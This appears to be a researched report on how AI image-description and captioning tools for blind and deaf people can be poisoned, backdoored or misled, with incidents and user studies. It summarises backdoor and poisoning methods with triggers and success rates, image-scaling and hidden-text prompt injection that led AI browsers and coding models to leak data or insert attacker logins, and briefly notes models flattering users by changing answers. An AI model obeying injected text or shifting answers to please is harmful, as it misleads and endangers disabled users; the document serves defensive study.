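To make a model leave people out of its descriptions whenever a yellow sticker is in view, an attacker adds the sticker to ordinary street photos, writes descriptions that omit the people, and puts these pairs where a developer will collect training data. When the developer trains the model, a computer adjusts the model's weights, θ, to make this sum as small as possible:

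Σ L( f_θ(x), c ) + Σ L( f_θ(x*), c* )

The first part covers the honest pairs of a photo x and a description c, and the second covers the attacker's pairs, x* and c*. As before, L measures how unlikely the model is to write the given description. An attacker who alters an image file has to compute the change, but here the developer's training does the computation. The model can learn both sets of pairs because only the attacker's photos contain the sticker. Once the developer releases the model, the attacker only has to get the sticker in front of someone's camera.

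An attack that makes a model permanently confuse two products, such as two brands of painkiller, needs no trigger. It can affect everyone who photographs the misidentified brand, including the developer's testers, so it is easier to discover than an attack that uses a trigger.

### Hidden triggers in pictures

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Object-oriented backdoor attack against image captioning*, added noise to the objects in 30% of the training photos and gave these photos the description "you are under attack". On one collection of photos, the model wrote this sentence for 95% of test photos with the noise, but also for 5% of those without it. The paper describes the loss of quality on ordinary photos as less than 1%, although one quality score fell from 59.1 to 56.7. A developer might well notice hundreds of identical descriptions in the training data, and a blind user would know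 at once that something was wrong.

Changing a single word of a description is much harder for a listener to notice, because the rest is still accurate. In *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) computed a faint pattern of 16 by 16 pixels that makes an object-detection model mistake a dog for a cat. They placed it in the middle of the dog in some training photos and changed only the word "dog" to "cat" in the descriptions. With 5% of the training data altered, two older models called the dog a cat in about 85% of test photos containing the pattern. The attack worked about as well on newer designs with 2.1% of the data altered.

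The pattern worked best on the animal itself. When the researchers moved the pattern from the centre of the dog to a corner of the box around the dog, the success rate fell from 86% to 51% or less. They added the pattern digitally and changed no colour value by more than 20 out of 255, so a printed copy might be too faint for a camera to record.

Lyu, Pang and colleagues (*TrojVLM*, 2024) used triggers that would be easier to print, including plain black, white and red squares, though they too added them digitally. They assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process, but retrained only BLIP-2's adaptor, a small component that passes information from the image encoder to the language model. The model inserted a chosen word, sentence or web address into an otherwise normal description for 97.6% to 99.7% of photos containing the square.

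Liu and Lao altered only the picture, and almost never got the exact phrase they wanted. A backdoor can therefore give an attacker far more control over the wording, which a fraudster would need in order to insert an account number. But the fraudster would have to choose the number before training the model, and could change it only by altering the model again.

### Teaching a model the wrong name

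Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, taught LLaVA-1.5 to mistake a check-engine light for a low-fuel light without using a trigger. They started with photos of low-fuel lights and truthful descriptions, then altered each photo by solving this problem:

minimise ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂, subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The attacker alters a photo of a low-fuel light so that the image encoder responds as if it showed a check-engine light. The calculation is the same as in attacks on the encoder alone, but it is applied to training photos instead of the user's photo. A person who reviews the altered photo and its caption sees a low-fuel light with a correct description. But the model learns from the pair to write "low fuel" in response to a check-engine light, and it then makes the same mistake with ordinary photos of check-engine lights.

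The researchers added between 5 and 200 altered pairs to 3,500 ordinary ones. With 50 altered pairs, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time for the warning lights, and more than 95% of the time in a similar test meant to make the model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. They also made the model describe junk food as healthy and video games as good for children's physical health. The video-game result is less impressive, because the model already gave that answer for about half of the photos without poisoning.

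The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean model on the VizWiz benchmark, which consists of photos and questions from blind people, so a developer who ran this test before releasing an update would probably not have noticed the poisoning.

The attacker does not need to know exactly which model the developer will train. Photos altered using two other models worked less often on LLaVA-1.5 but generally still had an effect. The attack also survived JPEG compression in three of four tasks. The researchers left LLaVA-1.5's image encoder unchanged during training, and retraining it might weaken the attack.

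### Backdoors in speech recognition

A backdoor can add a false sentence to a caption without changing the rest. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) describes how an attacker could poison the data used to fine-tune Whisper by adding an environmental sound to a recording and a chosen phrase to its transcript. The model learns to output that phrase when the audio contains the sound.

In *GhostWord* (2026), Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues replaced single words instead. Their trigger is about 0.4 seconds of quiet noise played over a spoken word. They added this noise to training recordings and replaced the word it covered in the transcript with one they chose, so that the same noise could later make a model transcribe "denied" as "allowed". With 10% of the recordings altered, the attack succeeded 83% to 93% of the time on four English models. The error rate for the surrounding words rose by only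 one or two percentage points.

This attack still requires someone to add the noise at the right moment, which is difficult in a live conversation. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, avoided the problem by using a particular person's voice as the trigger. They first trained the model to distinguish between speakers, then gave it recordings of the actor Judi Dench with false transcripts and recordings of other people with correct ones. They used only two minutes of Dench's real speech and generated another 18 minutes with voice-cloning software.

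Whisper's medium model transcribed new recordings of Dench as "I am hacked" 90% of the time. It did the same for 1.7% of recordings of other people. These are averages over three training runs, and the results for Dench varied considerably between runs. For four other actors, the average success rate was between 50% and 68%. Limiting the sound to the frequencies of a telephone call reduced the rate for Dench to 53%.

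An abusive partner could easily record two minutes of a friend's or doctor's voice, but would also need to get the altered model onto the deaf person's phone. A caption reading "I am hacked" would reveal the attack, so Krčo and colleagues also trained a model to add or remove a negation such as "not" when Dench spoke. The model did this in 35% of the recordings where such a change was possible, compared with 3.4% for the unaltered model.

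A backdoored model makes the change as it writes the caption, so the attacker doesn't have to anticipate the word "not", as someone playing sound during live speech would. But this backdoor also made captions worse for everyone, raising the word error rate on one set of ordinary recordings from 6.7% to 19.7%. A developer who tested the model might reject it for that reason alone.

| Work | What the attacker altered | Trigger | Success rate | Effect on ordinary inputs |
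|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhong and colleagues | 30% of training photos | Noise on the objects | 95–98% | Wording score fell by 1.2–2.4 points out of 100 |
| Fan and colleagues | 2.1–5% of training data | Faint square on one object | 81–90% | Wording score fell by 0.5–3.4 points out of 100 |
| Lyu and colleagues | BLIP-2's adaptor, with full control of training | Small square | 97.6–99.7% for descriptions | Little or no loss |
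| Xu and colleagues | 50 pairs added to 3,500 | None | Over 80% for warning lights | Similar VizWiz score |
| Nafez and colleagues | 10% of recordings, one word in each | Short noise over a word | 83–93% in English | No more errors than with 1% altered, in two English models |
| Krčo and colleagues | Whisper's medium model, using 20 minutes of one voice | That person's voice | 90% for a fixed sentence | Word error rate rose by 0.7–6.6 percentage points |

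### Number or share of poisoned examples

The 50 altered pairs in *Shadowcast* made up about 1.4% of the training data. If an attacker always needed that share, poisoning a collection of 100 million pairs would take 1.4 million altered ones. If the number of altered pairs matters rather than their share, 50 might still be enough. Xu and colleagues didn't vary the amount of ordinary data, so their experiment doesn't show which is true.

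In text models, the number of poisoned documents appears to matter much more than their share of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor across these sizes, even though the largest models learned from far more ordinary text. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is how a small developer would usually adapt a model.

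The figure of 250 does not apply directly to descriptions or captions. A written trigger can be identical every time, but a sticker looks different in each photo, so a model may need more examples to recognise it. The number also depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. When Nafez and colleagues raised the number of target words from four to ten without altering more recordings, the success rate on Whisper's small English model fell from 91% to 69%. To find the equivalent number for descriptions, researchers would have to keep the poisoned pairs the same while training on increasingly large collections of ordinary photos.

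### How an altered model could reach an assistive product

A small developer may download an open model instead of training one. Fan and colleagues backdoored ViT-GPT2, once the most-used description model on Hugging Face, with a success rate of 86%. An attacker could publish an altered copy and advertise it as better at describing food packaging, for example. If several apps adopted it, one upload would reach all their users, and ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal the backdoor.

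If a screen reader uses a local description model, as Narrator does on Copilot+ PCs, someone who controls the computer might be able to replace the model file and target one person. To reach every user, an attacker would have to alter the model before the company distributes it. With a local model, an investigator can examine the file that produced the false description after an attack.

When a company fine-tunes a model on users' photos, outsiders can contribute training data. The *Shadowcast* method suits this route because its descriptions are accurate, so an attacker could submit altered photos and let an honest volunteer or paid worker describe them. The attack might work less well than in the experiment, where Xu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the descriptions to emphasise the intended concept. The company might also discard most of the photos it receives.

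When a model runs on a server, the company can replace it without users installing anything. An outsider would find it hard to tamper with such an update, but Krčo and colleagues include a malicious insider and a compromised model provider among their possible attackers. The altered model could reach all users at once, and they would have no earlier copy to compare it with. Signing and pinning model versions can prevent an unnoticed replacement, but they don't help if the approved version already contains the backdoor.

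### Pictures that artists protect against AI training

Some artists use Glaze or Nightshade to slightly alter their pictures before posting them online. Glaze is meant to stop image generators from imitating an artist's style, and Nightshade is meant to poison the training of generators that use the pictures without permission. The paper *Nightshade* (2023) suggests that such tools could encourage AI companies to negotiate licences with the pictures' owners.

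*Nightshade* concerns models that make images from text, so its results do not show that a screen reader would give blind people a false description of a protected painting. For that to happen, a perturbation computed for an image generator would also have to mislead the model that describes the picture. By contrast, the altered photos in *Shadowcast* probably would mislead a description model with the same encoder, because the researchers computed them for that encoder.

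A direct test would compare several models' descriptions of the same artworks with and without protection. Artists can write their own alt text, which gives screen-reader users a description that the perturbation does not affect.

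## Incidents and tests of deployed products

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of someone manipulating an AI description or caption to harm a disabled person. The closest event is a series of pranks on talking pedestrian signals, which removed safety information that blind people rely on but did not involve AI descriptions. Security companies have used hidden text to mislead AI products on the market, but they usually showed that an attack could work without measuring how often it did.

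### Why a real case might stay unknown

*Incident 830* in the AI Incident Database covers accessibility overlays, which are add-ons that companies install to make their websites work for disabled visitors. Blind users complained that the AI in these overlays mislabelled content and interfered with their screen readers. The database classifies the harm as unintentional, although software assigned that label automatically.

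Judging by the same entry, few complaints reach a database of this kind. The entry groups several years of problems at many companies under one number, and its only source is a Financial Times article from April 2024. In 2023 alone, people in the United States filed more than 4,500 lawsuits over companies' weak compliance with accessibility rules.

A manipulated description would be even less likely to appear there. The victim would have to learn that the description was false, suspect that someone had caused the error deliberately, still have the picture or recording, and find someone willing to investigate. Suppose, for illustration, that one victim in ten suspects an attack, one in five of those has kept the evidence, and one in ten of those gets an investigation that becomes public. Then 1 attack in 500 would become public. At that rate, 500 attacks would have a 37% chance of producing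 no public case, and 1,500 would have a 5% chance. Nobody knows the real rates, but the lack of public cases is better evidence against very widespread attacks than against occasional ones.

Some victims also have reasons not to report manipulation. A blind person whose partner changed a label may depend on that partner for transport or money. When a victim does complain about a wrong description, the company may treat it as an ordinary error, improve the model and never look for an attacker.

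People can also mistake an ordinary error for an attack. When the BBC announced that Ncuti Gatwa would be the first Black performer cast as the lead in *Doctor Who*, YouTube's captions replaced his first name with a swear word, according to the podcast 99% Invisible. This was probably an accident, since speech recognition often fails on unfamiliar names, but a deaf viewer could reasonably have suspected a racist prank.

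### Talking pedestrian signals

Accessible pedestrian signals use speech and other sounds to let blind people know when to wait and when to cross. Many also have a vibrating button that deafblind people can feel. The speech is prerecorded and no AI system describes the traffic, so the attacks on these signals were not attacks on AI descriptions.

On 12 April 2025, a city employee in Palo Alto, California, noticed that the voice at one crossing was malfunctioning. According to KTVU's *Hacked crosswalk buttons play spoofed voices of tech billionaires*, staff then found the same problem at 12 downtown intersections, and the city said that someone might have tampered with them the day before. Pedestrians there and in nearby Menlo Park and Redwood City heard imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. In one message, the fake Zuckerberg told them that they could do nothing to stop companies from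 putting AI into every part of their lives.

The following week, crosswalk signals in Seattle played an imitation of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos asking people not to tax the rich. In GeekWire's *Seattle crosswalk buttons hacked to sound like Jeff Bezos*, the city's transport department said it was concerned that someone would "disregard the safety of people to make a political statement." AI probably generated the voices, according to experts in KUOW's *Seattle crosswalk signals with deepfake Bezos audio may have been hacked*, but it had no part in how the signals worked.

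Maintenance workers can connect to newer signals wirelessly with a phone and change a recording on site, and so can anyone else who knows the password. In *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password*, Hernandez cited emails, obtained under California's public-records law, showing that Caltrans, the state transport department, had never changed the manufacturer's password on its signals. SFist's *Now We Know How Hackers Reprogrammed Peninsula Crosswalks* (2025) gave the same explanation for Palo Alto, but the city declined to give The Almanac a cause.

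| Place | Date | Signals affected | Explanation of how the attackers gained access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto | April 2025 | 12 intersections | None from the city |
| Menlo Park | April 2025 | Number unclear; all run by Caltrans | Caltrans had kept the factory password |
| Redwood City | April 2025 | 4 intersections | A city official blamed access to the manufacturer's app |
| Seattle | April 2025 | 5 intersections or more | None from the city; a university researcher suspected factory passwords |
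| Denver | March 2026 | 2 devices | The city had kept the factory password on new devices |

The figure for Redwood City comes from Daily Dot's *Redwood City crosswalk hack targeting tech billionaires*. Seattle's transport department removed messages from six crosswalks, according to KUOW's *Seattle crosswalks hacked with audio deepfake of Jeff Bezos*. This is consistent with a count of five intersections, because one intersection can have several crosswalks.

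All three Californian authorities switched off the affected voices, which stopped the fake messages but also left blind pedestrians without the real ones until repairs were finished. Caltrans and Redwood City later told The Almanac that their signals were working again. The manufacturer, Polara, added a limit on wrong password attempts and gave cities a way to turn off wireless access.

Lainey Feingold, a lawyer who had helped blind advocates negotiate for talking signals in San Francisco, objected to both the prank and the cities' response in LFLegal's *Hacking Accessible Pedestrian Signals is Not a Joke* (2025). She compared the prank to covering a visual walk sign with a political message. She argued that disabling the voice before restoring the safety information violated blind people's civil rights, regardless of the message. She also criticised news reports for not explaining why the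 signals spoke at all. Blind experts had spent years working out details with San Francisco's traffic engineers, including the announcements' exact wording.

Jessie Lorenz, a blind technology professional who took part in those negotiations, told Feingold that she uses the signals to cross complex streets safely. Lorenz pointed out that most people with vision loss are older adults, who were unlikely to be the intended audience for a joke about Musk.

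HSToday's *IoT Devices Make Municipal Infrastructure an Easy Target for Cyberattackers* states that nobody was injured in California, but an injury count would not include a blind person who waited through several lights, took a longer route or had to ask a stranger for help.

Sighted pedestrians heard the same fake messages but could still look at the light, so only blind people lost the information they needed. In the deepfake cases described earlier, the source itself was also false, but the loss was not limited to blind people. The imitation voices at least made the tampering obvious. A Palo Alto resident quoted by SFist called it a funny prank but said that telling people to cross when traffic had a green light would have been malicious.

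In March 2026, attackers hacked crosswalks in Denver. Denverite's *How hackers got Denver crosswalks to hate on Trump* (2026) reported that one device mixed insults about Donald Trump into its usual announcements, in its normal artificial voice. One message began "The walk signal is on", according to Colorado Politics' *Hacked crosswalks in Denver sound anti-Trump messages* (2026). If a device played those words at the wrong moment without an insult, a blind person would have little reason to doubt them.

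Denver's devices were new and still in bags. They had recently received power but were not yet meant to be in use. The city changed the passwords afterwards, 11 months after the Californian attacks made the same weakness national news. A neighbour interviewed in CBS News' *Denver crosswalks hacked to transmit vulgar anti-Trump messaging* loved the messages and wanted his own recording.

### Flashing images sent to people with epilepsy

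The people who altered the signals may not have thought about blind pedestrians, but other attackers have used media specifically to injure disabled people. In November 2019, during Epilepsy Awareness Month in the United States, people posted flashing videos and animated images on Twitter and tagged the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity, so that its followers would see them. About 3% of people with epilepsy have the photosensitive form, in which flashing light can trigger seizures. The foundation identified about 30 accounts and filed criminal complaints.

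In 2020, attackers posted flashing images to followers of the Epilepsy Society, a British charity, while Zach Eagling, a boy with epilepsy, was raising money for it. His family and the charity campaigned for what became known as Zach's Law. This law, section 183 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, makes it an offence to send flashing images electronically intending to harm someone with epilepsy. The offence came into force in January 2024 and carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Harm includes alarm and distress as well as seizures, and prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone had a seizure.

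These attackers needed no technical skill and seem to have had nothing to gain except the suffering of strangers. That makes it more believable that someone would put slurs into image descriptions for blind people, and more likely that they would choose the simplest method, such as writing abusive alt text.

The epilepsy attacks were much easier to discover than a false description would be. The posts stayed on Twitter under account names, where the charity could collect them, and anyone who saw one could tell what it was for. The British offence covers only flashing images, so it would not apply to someone who made an app give a blind person false directions.

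### Text that appears when a product shrinks a picture

In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security consultancy Trail of Bits hid instructions in large pictures that AI products shrink before passing them to the model. A person looking at the full-size picture could not see the instructions, but they appeared in the smaller version that the model received.

Software that shrinks a picture calculates each pixel of the small version from some of the pixels in the large one:

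y = Σ wᵢ xᵢ

Here y is the new pixel, each xᵢ is an original pixel, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The simplest method gives one original pixel a weight of 1 and the others 0. When it shrinks a picture from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, it keeps one pixel in 16, so an attacker who changes about 6% of the pixels can control the whole small picture. To a sighted person, the changes may look like faint specks. Other methods use more of the original pixels but may give a few of them most of the weight. If the software weights all 16 equally, the attacker has to change the original picture much more for the same result.

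TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* traces the idea to a 2020 paper from the Technical University of Braunschweig. Trail of Bits applied it to current products, including Gemini's website, Google Assistant on Android and Genspark, another company's AI assistant. In one demonstration, hidden text made a Google tool send a user's calendar data to an outside email address without the user's approval.

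A demonstration like this shows that at least one prepared picture worked on one version of a product. It does not show how often the attack works, how many criminals use it, or whether the product remained vulnerable after its maker learned of the problem. Trail of Bits sells security services, and its findings did not go through scientific peer review. The company published its software for making such pictures, so other researchers can check the claim, but criminals can also use the software.

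None of the products Trail of Bits named was made specifically for blind people, although blind people use general assistants such as Gemini. The tests do not show whether Guided Vision is vulnerable, because Google launched it inside Gemini Live more than a year later.

An attacker has little need to hide the text from a blind person who is alone. Hiding it matters more when sighted people see the picture first, for example when a relative forwards a photo of a party invitation. The attack also depends on the exact arrangement of pixels in a file, which photographing a printed copy would almost certainly destroy. The signs tested in front of smart glasses didn't have this weakness, because their text was large enough for the camera to read.

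TechRadar lists a preview of the shrunken picture among the recommended protections. A sighted user could spot the hidden text in the preview, but a blind user would need a trustworthy description of the preview, and that description might come from the same model the text was meant to mislead.

Captions may have a similar weakness, because software also converts audio to a different format before a model processes it. The summary of a Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), lists audio conversion as a possible route for prompt injection but gives no results for captions.

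### Hidden text in web pages and screenshots

An AI browser can summarise a page, answer questions about it and take actions such as sending an email. This could help a blind person use a badly designed website, but the model has to process text that strangers wrote. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib reported that Perplexity's Comet browser could follow instructions hidden in a web page. Their second article, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, extended the attack to hard-to-see text in screenshots.

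Both researchers work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing a similar assistant, so the company benefits when people worry about Comet. But Trail of Bits also found problems, identifying four ways to make Comet's assistant reveal private data from a user's Gmail account. The attacks imitated security checks, system instructions and requests from the user.

Chaikin and Sahib, quoted on Willison's technology blog, warned that someone signed in to a bank or email account could lose money or private data just by asking an AI browser to summarize a Reddit post. Unlike an ordinary description app, an AI browser can act before the person has heard anything. Being suspicious then protects the person only if the browser asks for confirmation, and the misled model may have worded that request.

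Blind people may notice some hidden text that sighted people miss. A screen reader normally reads white text on a white page aloud because it ignores the text's colour, so someone listening to the page directly might hear the suspicious instruction. They would lose that chance if they asked the AI for a summary, or if the text was inside an image that the screen reader could not read.

The security company DeepKeep claims that more recent models still have the problem. According to IT-Online, DeepKeep used text hidden in images to mislead two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2). In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system that gave the attacker full control of the website. DeepKeep also distorted the text so that a scanner could no longer recognise it but the model could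 still read it.

DeepKeep sells protection for AI systems, and the article gives no success rates. The test used a coding task, where a model has many opportunities to add something unnoticed. A listener might more easily notice an unexpected addition to a two-sentence image description, unless it was something as ordinary as a changed date.

### Decoy subtitles on YouTube

The YouTuber f4mi put decoy text in her subtitle files to stop other channels from using AI to copy her videos, which they often do by working from the subtitles. She made the text transparent, gave it zero size and placed it outside the picture. It combined old books with AI-generated passages containing deliberate falsehoods, according to Net Influencer. An AI summariser that read the file would have trouble separating the decoy text from her real words.

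The YouTuber was defending her own work and meant to target the copying software. Hackaday reported that her method did not affect the on-screen subtitles for people who need them. But PC Gamer's *One YouTuber has been poisoning AI tools that access her videos* reported that it had caused phones to crash, which would interrupt the video for both deaf and hearing viewers.

A deafblind person may read a video's transcript on a braille display, where text size, colour and position have no effect. If the transcript came from the altered file, it could include the decoy text. A deaf person who asked an AI system to summarise the video could also receive the false passages, even though the visible subtitles were correct. A creator could publish a separate, clean transcript for braille readers, but the copying software could then use that instead.

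## Studies with blind and deaf people: who notices a false description

Blind people often catch AI descriptions that contradict what they know or can feel, but in experiments some also accepted descriptions that were completely wrong. Participants in these studies faced ordinary errors or deepfakes, not attacks on descriptions or captions. Their reactions are still relevant because a listener hears the same false sentence whatever caused it, although an attacker can choose a believable one.

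### Explaining away a wrong description

In a 2017 study, *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues gave six blind Twitter users 14 tweets, each with a picture and a description written by Microsoft's software. Six descriptions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers told the participants beforehand that a computer had written the descriptions and that some would be wrong. They also explained that an opening such as "I'm not really sure but I think" signalled low confidence in the description.

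One tweet by Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the description was of a man doing a skateboard trick at night. A 56-year-old participant suggested that an older man on a skateboard would fit the message. She had said she trusted the descriptions only about half the time, and that her daughter checks pictures before she shares them. But she said she would probably have shared this one as a photo of a skateboarder, and that her friends would have objected to her posting about politics.

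Another tweet linked to a New York Times article asking why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's *David*, one with an arm around the other, but the software described it as a person with a tennis racquet. One participant guessed that the player might be gay. Another assumed that the article would explain the racquet and became curious to read it. He accepted that the object might turn out to be a badminton racquet or a beach ball, which would have been a much smaller error than the real one.

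Context did not protect these readers from false descriptions, because they could think of a story that connected the description to the tweet. Such a story is harder to find for an electricity bill, and someone who hears about a skateboard on a bill would probably take another photo. The study was also small, and participants did not have to act on the descriptions.

### Wording that stresses doubt

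MacLeod and colleagues then tested wording in an online experiment with 100 blind and low-vision people, who each heard ten tweets. Some participants heard how likely each description was to be right, such as an 80% chance that a picture showed a cat on a counter. Others heard how likely it was to be wrong, such as a 20% chance that the picture did not show this. Two other groups heard similar statements in words instead of percentages.

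The warnings of error made people slightly more sceptical of descriptions that did not fit the tweet. People who heard a warning rated their trust in those descriptions at an average of 1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0 among people who heard the positive wording. They also found the ill-fitting descriptions less helpful (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5) and the well-fitting ones slightly more helpful (4.0 against 3.8). Percentages and words worked about equally well.

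These differences are small, and the evidence for them is weaker than the published significance levels suggest, because the statistical test appears to have treated the 400 ratings as independent even though 100 people gave four each. After hearing all ten tweets, the groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the software overall.

The wording also depended on the software's confidence score, which could be badly wrong. The software gave 98% confidence to a caption that described a photo of an alligator on a golf course as a horse in a field. For this picture, some participants read that there was no way the software was wrong, even in the wording meant to stress doubt. A successful targeted attack would often cause the same problem, because it raises the probability that the model assigns to the false sentence. An app that reported this probability would make the false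 sentence more convincing.

### Comparing several descriptions

Blind people who doubt one app often try another. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a prototype that compares descriptions for them. (MLLM, short for multimodal large language model, is a broader term for the kind of model in these apps.) It collected three descriptions of each picture from each of three models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another model merged all nine into one text that kept the differences, such as whether a table top was marble, glass or wood. It also summarized where the models agreed and disagreed.

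Fifteen blind people, six of whom could perceive light, each examined nine pictures. The researchers chose difficult ones, including blurred photos, a map, charts and pictures that raised questions of taste. Each participant heard a single description for three pictures, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged text with its summary for the remaining three. They had up to four minutes per picture to name any claim that was probably false, impossible to verify from the picture, or an opinion.

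| | Single description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that participants called unreliable | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| False claims correctly identified | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Unverifiable claims correctly identified | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average rating of reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Each column covers 45 viewings, so people with a single description identified a false claim only about once every six viewings. They identified many more when they could compare descriptions. False alarms made up 22% of the claims they called false or unverifiable when they had one description and 12.5% when they had the merged text, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything.

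These counts are not detection rates, though, because nine descriptions normally contain more false claims than one, so the participants had more to find. All the pictures were difficult, so the experiment does not show whether the same display would make people distrust accurate descriptions of easy pictures.

When participants had a single description, they mostly doubted claims because details were missing or the wording was hesitant. One person considered the description of a chart about Taylor Swift's albums very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. When participants had several descriptions, they called 219 claims unreliable, 209 of them because the descriptions disagreed. Disagreement sometimes misled them. One participant doubted a correct claim that a map showed Romania, because only some of the models' descriptions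 included it.

Comparing descriptions from several models should therefore work best against an attack that misleads only one of them. A perturbation computed for one open model often fails on others, so the false description would stand out. A printed sign can mislead several models, as the text about stairs did in the smart-glasses experiments. If all the models give the same false answer, comparing them could make people more likely to believe it, because people take agreement as evidence. One of Chen and colleagues' participants said she felt fairly secure about anything all the models agreed on.

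Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred some form of comparison to a single description, but 13 found the plain list of descriptions too much to process. A screen reader reads items one at a time, so the listener has to remember the first description while hearing the ninth. People can also use differences between descriptions to decide what to check by other means. When one model described a medicine bottle as square and another described it as round, one participant pointed out that he could hold the bottle to find out, and would then trust the mistaken model less.

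### Deaf and hard-of-hearing people judging deepfakes

*What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, published September 2026) tested how well people with different hearing abilities recognise false videos. Each of the 80 participants watched 30 short clips of politicians and newscasters. Of the participants, 31 were hearing, 15 were hard of hearing, 17 were deaf and 17 used cochlear implants. Half of the clips were real. The others had a false voice, a false face or false mouth movements, or a combination of these.

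| Group | Real clips judged real | Only the voice false | Only the picture false | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 88.8% | 90.3% | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| Hard of hearing | 71.1% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 85.9% |
| Cochlear-implant users | 73.3% | 79.4% | 85.3% | 84.3% |
| Deaf | 66.7% | 41.2% | 86.8% | 85.0% |

*The last three columns give the share of fake clips that participants correctly judged to be fake.*

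Deaf participants did as well as hearing ones when they could see the manipulation. When only the voice was false, they correctly identified 41.2% of the clips as false (95% confidence interval 26% to 58%), based on only 34 judgments, two from each person. They judged the other 59% to be real, which was not significantly different from the 67% of real clips they judged to be real. They had no evidence of the manipulation, so being more careful would not have helped. Many of their mistakes were confident. When they felt sure about a clip with a false voice, they were wrong 68% of the time, compared with 4% for hearing participants.

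Pasternak and colleagues tested false media and deliberately left out captions, because the quality of the captions would have affected the results. They argue that captions pass on a deepfake's message without the odd tone or distortion that might have exposed it, and cite research in which people who had only a transcript detected fake speech at close to chance level.

Sharevski and colleagues (2024) tested whether blind listeners could recognise audio deepfakes. The study did not test whether they notice when an app falsely describes a genuine picture.

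Some of the deaf participants' skills might help people notice false captions. The participants often looked at the mouth and noticed blur or throat movements that did not fit the speech. Someone who lipreads might see that a speaker's mouth doesn't match the caption, at least for words that look different on the lips. A "not" missing from the caption of a fast sentence would be much harder to notice.

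Overall, the deaf, hard-of-hearing and cochlear-implant participants also called 30% of the real clips fake, compared with 11% for hearing participants. If only one clip in 100 were fake and people judged clips in the same way, the first group would wrongly reject about 29 real clips for every fake one they encountered. A person who was that suspicious of captions would reject a lot of true information.

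### How people check descriptions in daily life

Three interview and diary studies describe what blind people do when they can use their hands, their surroundings and other people. *Misfitting With AI* draws on 2023 interviews with 26 people who used description apps daily or weekly. Only seven used Be My AI, which was new at the time, so much of the group's experience was with older apps. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 418 interactions with Be My AI, 55 in a laboratory and 363 in daily life over ten days. Its 11 participants were all blind, seven legally and four totally. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with six people about explanations and trust.

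The last column of this table is a judgment based on how each check works, since none of the three studies included an attack.

| Check | Example from a study | False statement it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | A bag of salad could not have expired as long ago as February 2024 (Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues) | An expiry date that is a few days too late |
| Touch | A shirt that the app called light blue felt like the lavender one (*Misfitting With AI*) | The wrong dose on the right bottle |
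| Barcode | A barcode identified a can as beans before the AI described it (Sakib and colleagues) | Anything that differs between two cans of the same product |
| Several photos | A participant takes three or four from different angles (Sakib and colleagues) | An answer caused by a sticker that appears in all of them |
| Second source | A participant looks up unfamiliar brands online (*Misfitting With AI*) | A familiar brand in place of the real one |
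| Another person | A human reader caught errors about a tax form (Hanuschock and Silverman) | Anything the user does not think to ask about |

Taking several photos works well against random errors. If a model misidentifies an object in 10% of photos and the errors are independent, it will be wrong three times in a row once in 1,000 attempts. A sticker that misleads the model in 90% of photos would produce three wrong answers 73% of the time. The participant in Sakib and colleagues' study believes the app once it has said "bottle" three times, so the check would increase her confidence in a false answer. Taking photos from very different angles might help, because printed signs mislead models much less often when photographed from far to the side.

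Many people also question the app itself. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants said that when they asked whether a shirt was really red, the app apologised and called it maroon. The second answer may not have been better, since models sometimes change their answers to match whatever the user suggests. They can also repeat a mistake. In *Misfitting With AI*, Be My AI described a participant's white cane as a hiking pole, even after the participant asked whether it might be a white cane.

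A second app can't always check the first one's description. One person realised that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order because they knew roughly how the buttons were arranged. Seeing AI couldn't confirm the order because the buttons were labelled with symbols instead of text.

### When people do not check

Most of these checks start when someone suspects an error. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* asks a sighted person for help when something seems wrong and the matter is important. A believable lie would not prompt this participant to ask, even about something important. People also check less when little is at stake. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants would double-check a medicine but doesn't care whether a can contains Coke or Pepsi.

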